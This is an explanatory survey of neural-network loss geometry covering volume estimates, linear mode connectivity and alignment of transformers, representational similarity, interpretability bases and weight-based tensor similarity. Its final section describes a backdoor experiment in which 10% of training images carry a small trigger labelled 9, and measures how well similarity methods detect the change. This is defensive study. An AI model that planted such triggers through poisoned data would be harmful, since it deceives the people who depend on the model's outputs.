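A single volume also doesn't show how the low-loss region changes shape further from the anchor. Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, measure local entropy, which describes how much low-loss volume there is at each distance. They average exp(−100 × loss) over all networks at distance r from the anchor, then divide the logarithm of this average by the number of parameters. The loss includes a small penalty on large weights. Because good networks are rare at a given distance, Bae and Jeong first sample networks without regard to prediction loss, then increase its influence on the sampling in steps.

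They trained small networks on 512 labelled points in a square. In some datasets each label filled large areas, while in others the two labels were thoroughly mixed. With mixed labels, local entropy fell much more sharply close to the anchor. Further out, it fell slowly and at a similar rate for all datasets. Randomizing the labels of MNIST images had a similar but stronger effect near the anchor.

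Bae and Jeong found that the rate of decline divided by distance first rose and then fell as r increased. Curvature at the anchor can't explain the rise. If curvature were fixed, the best networks at every distance would lie in the flattest directions, and the ratio could only stay constant or fall. Two anchors with the same curvature could therefore have very different amounts of low-loss space at larger distances. The measure groups networks by loss, so it doesn't show whether they compute the same function as the anchor. At a distance of 1 (the root-mean-square change per weight), the sampled networks correctly classified about 93% of the training points for the least mixed labels, but only 60% for the most mixed.

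### Whether training follows volume

Even an exact volume would not give the probability that training finds a region. Scherlis and Belrose split the odds between two low-loss regions, R and S, into two parts:

log(P(R)/P(S)) = log(ratio of initial volumes) + log(ratio of average densities)

The second part measures how much more strongly training concentrates networks in one region than in the other, relative to the initial distribution. Under the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so this part would be zero for regions with equal loss.

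Gradient descent doesn't behave this way within a region. For example, on the loss ½(100x² + y²), gradient descent with very small steps shrinks x by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ in the time it takes to halve y. A Bayesian posterior would be only ten times narrower in x than in y. Scherlis and Belrose favour a weaker version, in which volume determines how likely training is to reach each region but not where it ends up within it.

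They also suggest this could explain why adaptive optimizers such as Adam often generalize worse than plain gradient descent. If simple functions generalize well because they take up more parameter space, an optimizer that partly corrects for the uneven map from parameters to functions would lose some of that advantage. The natural gradient, which measures steps by their effect on the outputs, should then generalize especially badly.

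In a more direct test in 2022, Chiang and colleagues replaced gradient descent with random sampling, drawing weights until they found a network that fitted a very small training set. These networks generalized about as well as ones trained by gradient descent, which suggests that volume was enough to explain their generalization. Later experiments had mixed results. In one set, networks found by random sampling generalized poorly. Another set used a method from molecular dynamics to estimate volumes, and its results supported the hypothesis.

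In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the conflicting experiments had used datasets of different sizes. They studied sizes in between, using binary networks and a sampling method that estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. This method counts all the good networks together, so many small regions can outweigh a large one. Networks found by gradient-based training usually generalized better than randomly sampled ones, but their advantage shrank as the training set grew. Volume may therefore explain more of why networks generalize when they are trained on larger datasets, but these experiments don't show whether the trend continues at the scale of modern models.

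## Whether independently trained networks are connected

To compare two trained networks, researchers often draw a straight line between their weights and measure the loss along it. If the weights are θ_A and θ_B, the network at position λ on the line has weights (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, with λ running from 0 to 1. The barrier is the largest rise of the loss above the interpolated loss of the two ends:

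B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ of [L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − (1 − λ)L(θ_A) − λL(θ_B)]

Two networks with similar losses and a barrier near zero are linearly mode connected, where a "mode" is a low-loss solution that training finds. Some papers compute the barrier by subtracting the plain average of the two networks' losses instead, which gives the same number when those losses are equal.

In 2018, groups led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler found curved low-loss paths between independently trained networks. Along a straight path, the loss usually rises. *REPAIR* (2022) reports that this rise, called the barrier, is typically large between two unmodified networks from separate training runs. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes two settings in which the loss stays low along a straight path. Either the networks share the early part of their training, as Jonathan Frankle and colleagues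 showed in 2020, or their weights are aligned first.

Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that renumbering the hidden units would be enough to remove the barriers between networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. In 2022 Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues published Git Re-Basin, a set of algorithms that search for such a renumbering, and found pairs of networks with no barrier between them. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method worked only for networks that used layer normalization and were 16 to 32 times wider than usual. *REPAIR* later extended the result to other kinds of network.

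### Swapping two hidden units

A network with two hidden units shows how the order of the units can create a barrier:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

A network with two hidden ReLU units and no biases computes f(x) = x when its incoming and outgoing weights are both (1, −1). Swapping the two units changes both pairs to (−1, 1) but leaves the function unchanged. Each of the four weights changes by 2, so the Euclidean distance between the two settings is √16 = 4.

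At position λ on the line between the two networks, every weight is 1 − 2λ times its starting value, and the output is (1 − 2λ)²x. At the midpoint all the weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. If the inputs are 1 and −1 and the correct output is x, the average squared error rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the barrier is 1. Undoing the swap puts both networks at the same point and removes the barrier.

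In this network, the loss must rise along any path, even a curved one. The first unit's outgoing weight has to go from 1 to −1, so it passes through zero. At that point only the second unit contributes, and a single unit without a bias outputs zero on at least one of the two inputs, so the average squared error is at least ½.

A third hidden unit solves the problem. If its outgoing weight starts at zero, we can give it the first unit's incoming weight, then gradually shift the first unit's outgoing weight onto it. The first unit is now free to replace the second in the same way, and the second can then replace the third. The output stays x throughout. Spare units like this help explain why wide networks are easier to connect.

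### Aligning transformers

Besides reordering of units, transformers have other symmetries, including rotations of the residual stream and invertible changes inside attention heads. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* compares three ways of choosing among these symmetries, including activation matching and weight matching. Activation matching pairs units that respond similarly to the same data. Weight matching brings the two networks' weights as close together as possible.

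The third method, learned matching, starts from the weight-matching solution and trains the symmetry transformations while keeping the original weights fixed. Each step picks a random λ between 0.4 and 0.6, builds the network at that position, and adjusts the transformations to lower that network's loss. A projection keeps every transformation an exact permutation or rotation.

The table shows barriers for small six-layer networks: image classifiers called vision transformers (ViTs), and language models of the GPT-2 type.

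| Alignment | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching left the permutations from weight matching almost unchanged. Most of the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation of the residual stream.

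Li and Shen extended learned matching to much larger models that other groups had trained and released. Their version, dual learned matching, trains transformations for both networks instead of only one. They fit the rotation and overall scale of the residual stream and the invertible matrices inside each head, but keep the permutations that weight matching finds. They minimize the average loss over the whole line, with λ drawn from 0 to 1.

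The next table shows barriers before and after this alignment. For ViT-L, a large vision transformer, the loss is measured on ImageNet. For the language models, it is measured on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In each pair of Pythia models, one trained on a text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed.

| Pair of models | Barrier before | Barrier after |
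|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia 160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Two 1.8B models trained on different text | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo 7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Before alignment, ViT-L's accuracy fell below 0.1% on the line between the two networks' weights. After alignment, it stayed at or above 69.4%, compared with 85.8% and 83.0% at the ends. For OLMo, another family of language models, the barrier is still large at 1.53 nats, which raises perplexity from about 11 at the ends to 52 in the middle.

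Weight matching, which aligns two networks by minimizing the distance between their weights, barely helped for these models. It lowered the barrier for Pythia 160M only from 6.28 to 6.04, and it raised the barrier for Pythia 410M from 4.99 to 5.65. So the alignment that brings the weights closest together can be a poor guide to whether a low-loss line exists between two networks.

### What a fitted barrier measures

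One-sided matching, which transforms only one network, can reach every path that dual matching can reach by transforming both. If we apply the same symmetry to both networks, every network on the line between them still computes the same function. Li and Shen use this fact to prove that any pair of transformations is equivalent to transforming only one network. Yet they got a barrier of 0.27 for Pythia 160M with one-sided matching and 0.18 with dual matching, so the one-sided search had missed a better alignment that was available to it.

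A barrier that remains after alignment is an upper limit on the lowest possible barrier. It could remain because the networks learned different functions, or only because the search failed to find a better alignment, as *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) explains for permutations. Either explanation could also account for OLMo's 1.53.

A low barrier after alignment shows only that a low-loss line connects some set of weights equivalent to the first network's and some set equivalent to the second's. The line between the original weights still has a high barrier, so averaging the released Pythia 160M files will produce a broken model.

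Fitting the alignment to the loss can also improve the networks on the line. The perplexities for Pythia 6.9B on WikiText show this:

| Position λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 13.4 | 16.2 | 92.8 | 557.8 | 87.7 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| After alignment | 13.2 | 9.7 | 11.1 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 9.8 | 13.0 |

After alignment, the networks a tenth of the way along the path perform much better than those at either end. This is probably because Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText, which adapted the networks in between to Wikipedia's style. Symmetries can change what these interior networks compute, but not what the end networks compute. The training also had many parameters to adjust, since the rotation alone has about 8.4 million free parameters in this model.

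The reported barrier of 0.18 compares the midpoint with the unadapted ends. Measured from the lowest point on the line, the loss rises by ln(15.7/9.7) ≈ 0.48 nats. The loss still peaks between the two networks, but the barrier formula counts only the part of the peak above the loss at the ends.

Other tests show a larger loss of ability. Li and Shen tested aligned, interpolated models on multiple-choice questions without further training. For Pythia 410M, accuracy on science questions was 60.0%, compared with 81.5% for the original model and 31.5% for interpolation without alignment. On two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, it was 55.7%, compared with 66.4% for the original and 55.4% without alignment. The WikiText barrier for this pair was only 0.37. Li and Shen suggest that aligning on more data might preserve more of these abilities.

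### Bent paths and different optimizers

The optimizer might also affect whether two networks are connected. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, with Muon, a newer one that treats each weight matrix as a whole. They trained small GPT-2-type models on five text collections. After learned matching, straight lines between models trained with the same optimizer still had barriers of 0.18 to 0.45.

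They then allowed one bend in the path, at a third set of weights, which they trained together with the alignment to keep the loss low on both halves. On a collection of books, this lowered the barrier from 0.34 to 0.05 for AdamW and from 0.32 to 0.04 for Muon.

A bent path also connected an AdamW model to a Muon model. The loss was 3.51 at one end, 3.48 at the other, and at most 3.55 at the reported points in between. Along the path, the stable rank of one weight matrix, which measures how evenly the matrix acts in different directions, rose from 61 to 140.

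Bent paths are weaker evidence of similarity than straight ones, because the bend has as many trainable parameters as a whole network. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) state the proposition that, with enough spare parameters, a continuous low-loss path exists between any two minimizers, even if they rely on completely different features of the input. A low-loss curve between two wide networks is therefore almost no evidence that they are alike.

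In narrow networks, the choice of optimizer can determine which of several separate groups of solutions training reaches. Zhang and colleagues construct a problem for two hidden units in which the zero-loss solutions form disconnected pieces. AdamW and Muon limit the size of the weights differently, so the solutions they allow lie in different pieces, and every path between those pieces reaches a loss of at least ½. The obstacle is the same as in the swapped-units example, because each unit handles inputs that the other can't, and neither can switch roles without leaving some inputs unhandled. They also prove that for sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, the solutions allowed by any one of these optimizers' limits form a connected set.

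### Outputs along a low-loss path

The barrier is defined by loss, so the outputs can change along a path that has no barrier. If the correct output is 1.05x, networks A, at (w, a) = (1, 1), and C, at (1, 1.1), have equal loss. The network halfway between them is exactly right, and the loss everywhere between A and C is lower than at either end. The barrier is therefore zero, although C's outputs are 10% larger than A's.

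Two networks that differ only in the weights of a linear last layer have no loss barrier between them under squared error or the usual classification loss, however different their outputs are. Each network on the straight line between their weights outputs a weighted average of their outputs, and for these losses, the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. For example, the networks with a = 0 and a = 2.1 output 0 and 2.1x, but their losses are equal and there is no barrier between them.

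If the loss stays close to zero along the whole path, the outputs on the data can change much less. Even then, squared error makes output changes look small. Starting from an exact fit, a root-mean-square output change of 0.01 raises the loss by only 0.0001.

In 2019, Stanislav Fort and colleagues argued that low-loss paths may connect independently trained networks in weight space without connecting them in the space of predictions, since networks from different random starts make distinctly different predictions.

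Lanzillotta and Hofmann copied a partly trained digit classifier into two "siblings", continued training each with the examples in a different order, and then measured the loss and outputs of networks on the line between their weights. Most sibling pairs kept a low loss along the line, and pairs that separated later in training had more similar outputs. But on test images, the outputs varied noticeably even where the loss and error rate were stable. Independently trained pairs had much larger barriers, but Lanzillotta and Hofmann did not first align the weights of those networks.

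Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 at 16 times the usual width, formed 50 pairs and aligned each pair by weight matching. They then counted the predictions that changed along the line between the two networks' weights. Accuracy peaked about a tenth of the way from each end, where it was 0.18 percentage points higher than at that end. Without alignment, moving the same fraction of the way lowered accuracy slightly, and moving in a random direction had no effect.

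The predictions changed more than this small gain suggests. About 120 of the 10,000 test images got a different label from the one the nearer network gave. About 60 of those changes corrected an error, about 40 introduced one, and the rest replaced one wrong label with another.

Where the mixed network corrected an error, the far network had also given the right label in about 41 of the 60 cases, but an unrelated third network had done so in about 39, so the new labels did not come specifically from the network at the other end of the line. Mixing the two networks' weights also differed from averaging their scores to form an ensemble. The KL divergence between the weight-mixed network and that ensemble fell only modestly near the ends of the line. The barrier would not show any of these results, because it measures only the worst point on the path.

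For ViT-L, the accuracies alone imply that the more accurate endpoint and the least accurate network on the line between the aligned networks disagree on at least 16.4% of images. The path between AdamW and Muon models gives similar indirect evidence. Zhang and colleagues aligned a pair on one text collection and tested the path on another. Loss barely rose along the path on the first collection, but on the second the intermediate models had lower loss than interpolating between the endpoint losses would predict, so predictions must have changed along the path.

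### Why connected networks do not form classes

Two networks can each be connected to a third by a straight line with no barrier without being connected to each other that way. For example, when the correct output is always zero, the two-parameter network is correct at (0, 5), (0, 0) and (3, 0). The lines from (0, 5) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (3, 0) have no barrier, because one weight stays at zero along each line. But halfway from (0, 5) to (3, 0), the weights are (1.5, 2.5), and the output on input 1 is 3.75 instead of 0.

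Another difficulty is that alignment uses a different transformation for each pair of networks. If one renumbering aligns network B with A and another aligns D with A, the same renumberings may not align B with D. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) tests this by aligning networks to a common reference instead of to each other. For wide networks, this indirect alignment reduced the barrier significantly. The permutations varied widely between pairs, which suggests that there isn't one correct numbering to recover.

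*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* cites an analysis by Akira Ito and colleagues, who argue that aligning networks by weight matching generalizes across pairs better than choosing the alignment that lowers the loss on the path between them, which may overfit to one pair. The alignments with the lowest loss barriers could therefore be the least useful for putting many networks into shared coordinates.

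### Barriers and shared mechanisms

A high barrier might show that two networks differ, even if a low barrier doesn't show that they are alike. Lubana and colleagues propose a version of this claim. They describe each input by attributes, such as an object's shape and its background. A network is invariant to an attribute if changing that attribute at random does not raise the network's loss. They call two networks "mechanistically similar" if they are invariant to the same attributes.

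Despite its name, this definition is a form of the loss standard with much better test data. It compares losses on altered inputs rather than internal computation, so two networks that recognize shape through entirely different internal steps count as similar.

One conjecture is that if no low-loss straight line connects two minimizers, even after applying symmetries, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. The conjecture does not include the converse, and networks with different mechanisms can sometimes be linearly connected.

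In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to rely on a small box added to CIFAR-10 photographs at a position that revealed the class. Another ResNet-18, trained on ordinary photographs, ignored the box. The loss stayed low along quadratic curves between the two networks but not along straight lines, even after activation matching had renumbered the units.

Networks that had learned to use the box were then trained further on photographs without boxes. With small or medium learning rates, the network generally stayed linearly connected to its earlier version and kept relying on the box whenever one was present. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two versions, and the network stopped relying on the box.

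This suggested a method for changing what a network relies on. During further training, one loss term raises the loss along the line back to the original network, creating a barrier. Another term makes the average representation of each class the same with and without boxes. The table shows test accuracy after further training on 2,500 ordinary photographs, for networks first trained on data in which 60% of the images had boxes.

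| Test images | Ordinary further training, small learning rate | With the two extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the right class | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, photograph replaced at random | 90.1% | 8.75% |

The network still mostly followed the box after the ordinary method, but nearly ignored it after the new one. This only partly supports the conjecture, because the second extra term directly targets reliance on the box. Lubana and colleagues found that both terms were important. The new method worked less well on CIFAR-100, where accuracy in the same setting was 42.7% without boxes, 65.0% with helpful boxes and 36.4% with random ones.

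A 2022 study of language models by Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues provides some independent support. According to Lubana and colleagues, it found that models without a linear connection generalized differently and relied on different attributes of the text. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) describes the study the same way and also derives new theoretical cases in which linear connectivity fails.

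The conjecture would be false without the condition about symmetries. The swapped-units network and its original compute the same function, so they share every invariance, yet the line between them has a barrier of 1. The condition also makes the conjecture hard to test, because researchers can't check every alignment.

Symmetries other than permutations matter in transformers, where rotations removed barriers that permutations had left. Lubana and colleagues, who tried permutations, had argued that other symmetries were unlikely to matter much for trained networks. Permutations can also leave barriers in convolutional networks. Kiss and colleagues report that large barriers remained after alignment in ResNet-20 at one or two times the usual width. Those networks had the same training data and procedure and differed only in their random seeds and the order of the data. Either they relied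 on different attributes, or a barrier that remains after permutation is not a reliable sign that two networks do so.

The further-training experiments avoid much of this problem. A network that starts from another's weights and changes only a little keeps its units in the same order, so alignment matters less. The experiments found that such a network stays connected to the original and keeps its old behavior, which is useful to know for anyone hoping to remove an unwanted behavior with a little clean data. The barriers at large learning rates are harder to interpret, because the units might have moved further.

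Taken literally, the conjecture also fails for f₁ and f₂ from the section on weights, which compute the same function. The incoming weights and bias of every hidden unit in f₂ are the negatives of those in f₁. At the midpoint of the line between the two networks, these weights and biases are all zero, so the output is −8 everywhere, whereas f₁ and f₂ both output −6 at the origin.

Renumbering and rescaling can't remove this barrier. The function has three creases and each network has only three units, so the function stays the same along the whole line only if every unit keeps its crease in place. If a unit is paired with its own reversed counterpart, its incoming weights pass through zero and the crease disappears. If it is paired with a different unit, the crease moves. Some network on the line therefore computes a different function, and its loss is higher if f₁ is the correct function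 and the test inputs cover enough of the plane.

The two networks have the same outputs, and so the same mechanisms by Lubana and colleagues' definition, but no permutation or rescaling lets a straight low-loss line connect them. The pair is artificial, and Lubana and colleagues are mainly concerned with trained networks. For those, a barrier could still be evidence of different mechanisms, but finding out would require testing the networks on altered inputs.

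## Whether the same outputs mean the same explanation

Two small networks can multiply four numbers in different ways. The hidden units compute x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ in network P, and x₁x₃ and x₂x₄ in network Q. Each network then multiplies its two hidden values, so both output x₁x₂x₃x₄ for every input.

"The output is the product of the four numbers" is a true explanation of both networks. "The first hidden unit multiplies the first two numbers" is true only of P, but comparing outputs could not show that it is false of Q. Changing a hidden value reveals the difference. On the input (1, 2, 3, 4), P's hidden values are 2 and 12, Q's are 3 and 8, and both networks output 24. Setting the first hidden unit to 1 changes P's output to 12 and Q's to 8.

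Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer trained networks into understandable algorithms, aims at the second kind of explanation. Researchers often check an explanation by testing whether it reproduces the network's outputs, so it matters how much they can infer about its internal steps from those outputs.

### When predictions match exactly

For many networks, the outputs do determine the last hidden layer, up to a linear map. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues study models that assign answer y on input x the probability

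p(y|x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here f(x) is the last layer's representation of the input x, and g(y) is a vector for each possible answer y. Both are vectors of M numbers. Language models such as GPT-2 and many classifiers have this form.

If we compare each answer with a reference answer y₀, the sum in the denominator cancels:

ln p(y|x) − ln p(y₀|x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

Now suppose that a second model, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. Choose M answers other than y₀, and let the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) be the rows of a matrix G, with G′ for the second model. Then G f(x) = G′ f′(x) for every input. If G has an inverse,

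f(x) = G⁻¹G′ f′(x)

The same matrix works for every input, so the two representations differ only by a fixed linear map. The theorem requires the representations and the answer vectors to span all M dimensions, which takes more than M possible answers. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, which is easily enough.

If a direction in one model's last layer separates nouns from verbs, some direction in the other model's last layer must also separate them. An explanation that relies on angles or distances between representations may not carry over, because a linear map can change both.

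The theorem covers only the last layer, and Nielsen and colleagues call the same question for earlier layers an open problem. Earlier layers can differ by more than a linear map, as they do in P and Q, since no weighted sum of x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ equals x₁x₃.

### When predictions match only closely

The result does not extend to models whose outputs differ by a small KL divergence. Suppose two models each have a two-dimensional representation and the same four possible answers: cat, dog, car and ship. In each model, the four answer vectors have length ρ and are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each picture's representation has length 1 and points in the same direction as the correct answer's vector. Around the circle, the answers are in the order cat, dog, car, ship in model 1 and cat, car, dog, ship in model 2.

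No linear map turns one model's representations into the other's. Cat and car are opposite each other in model 1 but at right angles in model 2, and a linear map always takes opposite vectors to opposite vectors. Yet the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is the same for every picture, shrinks rapidly as ρ grows:

| Length ρ of the answer vectors | Probability of the right answer | KL divergence, nats |
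|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00045 |

Two models can rank wrong answers differently. For a picture of a cat, model 1 might give dog a higher probability than car, while model 2 does the reverse. KL divergence weights the difference on each answer by that answer's probability, so these differences add almost nothing to it when both models give dog and car tiny probabilities. A small average KL can therefore hide differences on improbable answers as well as on rare inputs.

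Nielsen and colleagues prove that such pairs exist whenever there are more than M answers. In one simulation, they increased the length of the answer vectors from 3 to 18, and the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. Yet the average canonical correlation between the two representations never exceeded 0.001.

They propose a different distance between models, which gives improbable answers as much weight as probable ones. To compute its main terms, they divide each model's log-probabilities by a measure of how much they vary, then measure how much the difference between the two models' scaled values varies across inputs or across answers, and use the largest result. In the example with four answers, the division cancels ρ, so these terms stay the same however small KL becomes.

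If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of the two last-layer representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 0 means equal up to a certain kind of linear map. This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for a representation of two numbers and about 0.00065 for one of 768. The bound isn't tight, so the representations may be similar even when ε is larger than that.

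To see whether the problem occurs in practice, the researchers trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a two-dimensional last layer. Two had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. The average canonical correlation between the two networks' representations was 0.55.

The rearranged classes resemble those in the proof, but the two networks' predictions were not close, with an average KL divergence of about 1.1 nats. The experiment shows that networks with nearly equal loss can have different representations, a weaker result than the theorem.

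In another experiment, they trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, to classify points in a plane. Wider networks were closer to each other under the new distance and had more similar representations. Large networks may therefore avoid the worst cases. But these networks had two-dimensional representations and at most 18 possible answers, whereas a language model assigns negligible probability to nearly all of its tokens at each step.

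### Equally good solutions

Even networks with exactly equal outputs can differ in what one can read from their hidden layers. Suppose the right output is x₁, and the inputs x₁ and x₂ vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1. One linear network has hidden values x₁ and 0. Another has hidden values x₁ and x₂, but the outgoing weight from x₂ is zero. Both are always right, but they differ in three ways:

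- A linear decoder, or probe, can recover x₂ from the second network's hidden layer but not from the first's.
- A linear regression can predict the first network's hidden values from the second's, but not the reverse.
- Adding noise with variance σ² to the outgoing weights raises the average squared error by σ² in the first network and by 2σ² in the second.

Braun and colleagues describe all the optimal solutions of two-layer linear networks and identify families with different internal properties. The broadest family contains every solution that fits the training data. Networks in a narrower family also don't respond to input directions that never occur in training, which makes them the least sensitive to input noise. Of two other families, one minimizes the size of the weights and the other the size of the hidden activity, and both leave out irrelevant information such as x₂.

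One set of simulations used linear regression to predict one network's hidden values from another's, a common way to compare artificial networks with brains. The fit was slightly better on average when both networks computed the same function, but it depended more on which families the networks came from. In another simulation, the weights moved at random among equally good solutions. The outputs never changed, but a decoder trained on the hidden layer's initial values soon stopped working.

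A successful probe for x₂ would support the true claim that the second network represents x₂. But that representation explains nothing about the output, and the first network doesn't have it.

### Weights that do no work

The weights that carry x₂ into the second network's hidden layer are an example of the opposite problem. An explanation that covers every weight has to include many that don't affect the outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that such weights are a central obstacle to reverse engineering. They describe three sources of this freedom on a given dataset, which partly overlap with those behind flat oceans:

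- The activations in a layer can be linearly dependent. If two hidden units always have the same value, a unit that reads them with weights 3 and 2 could equally use 5 and 0. Each dependence of this kind frees one direction for every unit in the next layer.
- Later layers can ignore some changes. If only the sum of two units matters, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect. These directions are free for very small changes, but larger changes may affect the outputs.
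- Several ReLU units can be active on exactly the same inputs. One can then mix them in the same way as units that are always active. Attention heads with identical attention patterns allow something similar.

All three depend on the dataset. If the two units that always matched take different values on a new input, the weights (3, 2) and (5, 0) give different results. Weight decay reduces this risk because it pushes the weights towards (2.5, 2.5), where the output depends only on the sum of the two units. But training could also store a response to some unusual input by changing the weights in a direction that doesn't affect outputs on ordinary data.

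Bushnaq and colleagues proposed describing a network in a form that these freedoms don't affect. Their "interaction basis" drops directions in which a layer's activations never vary and directions that have no effect on later layers. It then chooses new axes for the rest, aiming for each feature to interact with few features in the next layer. This removes the first two sources of freedom but not the third. They conjectured that the result would be easier to interpret.

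### How the proposal fared

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version that uses only effects on the next layer. They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which orders directions by how much the activations vary along them, regardless of their effect on the output.

The method had some success with small networks. In five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, PCA produced about 14 irrelevant features in the middle layer, compared with 3 for the new basis. But the new basis did not consistently separate the frequencies these networks use for addition.

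In small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, one paper isolated a single direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles. To check this interpretation, it replaced the activation in that direction with the average for the correct category. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

The method did not work well on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others the researchers examined had no clear meaning. They could remove 80 to 95% of the connections between features while raising the loss by 0.1, but they could remove almost as many with PCA. They concluded that the method, in its current form, does not apply to large language models. One possible reason is that it allows no more features than a layer has dimensions, while a language model may store more.

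Later work from some of the same researchers splits up the parameters instead of the activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, which can outnumber its rows and columns. They train the pieces so that each input needs as few of them as possible. Removing the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, must leave the outputs nearly the same, even when the combination is chosen to change them the most.

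This last condition matters because errors can cancel. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 5, so neither piece counts as unneeded.

The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found many pieces with recognizable roles, including attention computations spread over several heads. They also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. The method's condition is stricter than requiring an explanation to reproduce the original outputs, because the explanation must also make correct predictions about many altered versions of the network.

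### A similarity computed from the weights

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, want a way to verify that two networks, or parts of networks, perform the same computation. They set three criteria for a good measure:

- It should depend on the models and not on a sample of data.
- It should ignore symmetries of the weights.
- It should be efficient to compute for large networks.

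They believe that no measure meets all three for ordinary networks, so they change the architecture. A bilinear layer computes

D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

where L, R and D are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. P and Q are built from such layers. The full version adds a constant 1 to the input, which allows linear terms and biases.

Each output of a single bilinear layer is a quadratic function, xᵀAx, where A is a matrix of coefficients calculated from the weights. Different matrices can give the same function. For example, A gives x₁x₂ if its only nonzero entry is a 1 in either row 1, column 2 or row 2, column 1. Averaging either matrix with its transpose puts ½ in both positions. After this averaging, two matrices are equal exactly when their functions are equal.

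Now suppose the inputs are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The average product of two outputs involves averages of xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ, which are zero unless the four indices match in pairs. Four indices can form pairs in three ways. One way pairs the indices within A and within B, and the other two pair indices of A with indices of B. For symmetric A and B, this gives

average of (xᵀAx)(xᵀBx) = 2 Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ + (trace of A)(trace of B)

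The left side compares outputs on Gaussian inputs and the right side uses only the weights, so for one layer the two comparisons are the same. Tensor similarity is this quantity divided by √(its value for A with itself × its value for B with itself), so it works like the cosine of an angle. For example, this quantity is 1 for x₁² and x₂², and 3 for each function with itself, so their similarity is ⅓.

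A similarity of 1 means that one function is a positive multiple of the other, so their outputs can still differ. For example, doubling every logit makes a classifier more confident but leaves the similarity at 1.

In deeper networks, the full table of coefficients is too large to build, so the procedure symmetrizes the layers one at a time. This can make networks that compute the same function look different. P and Q have identical outputs, but their layer-by-layer similarity is 0 because P's first layer has coefficients only for x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, while Q's has coefficients only for x₁x₃ and x₂x₄. Layer-by-layer similarity is therefore a poor test of whether deep networks compute the same function, but it does detect that P and Q take different steps.

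### Forgetting, modular addition and a hidden trigger

The first three tests used networks with a single bilinear layer, so this problem doesn't affect them. In the first, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network on photographs of house numbers, starting with the digits 0 to 4 and adding one digit at a time. They later removed the digit 9 from the training data and restored it. When they computed the similarity for the output "9" alone, the stages that included nines formed one group and those without nines another. CKA on the logits and a plain comparison of weights showed the change much less clearly.

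In the second test, a network learned addition modulo 113. It soon got every training example right, but its accuracy on new examples only later jumped from chance to perfect. Tensor similarity between saved checkpoints showed that the function kept changing well after that jump, and the frequencies that the network used for addition settled only near the end of training.

The third test concerned a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. In the training set, 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the corner and were labeled 9. The network answered 9 for 96% of marked images, and its accuracy on ordinary test images was 81%. The measure of how clearly each method detected the change was the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change minus the average between checkpoints on different sides.

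| Comparison | Difference in similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on marked images | 0.62 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |

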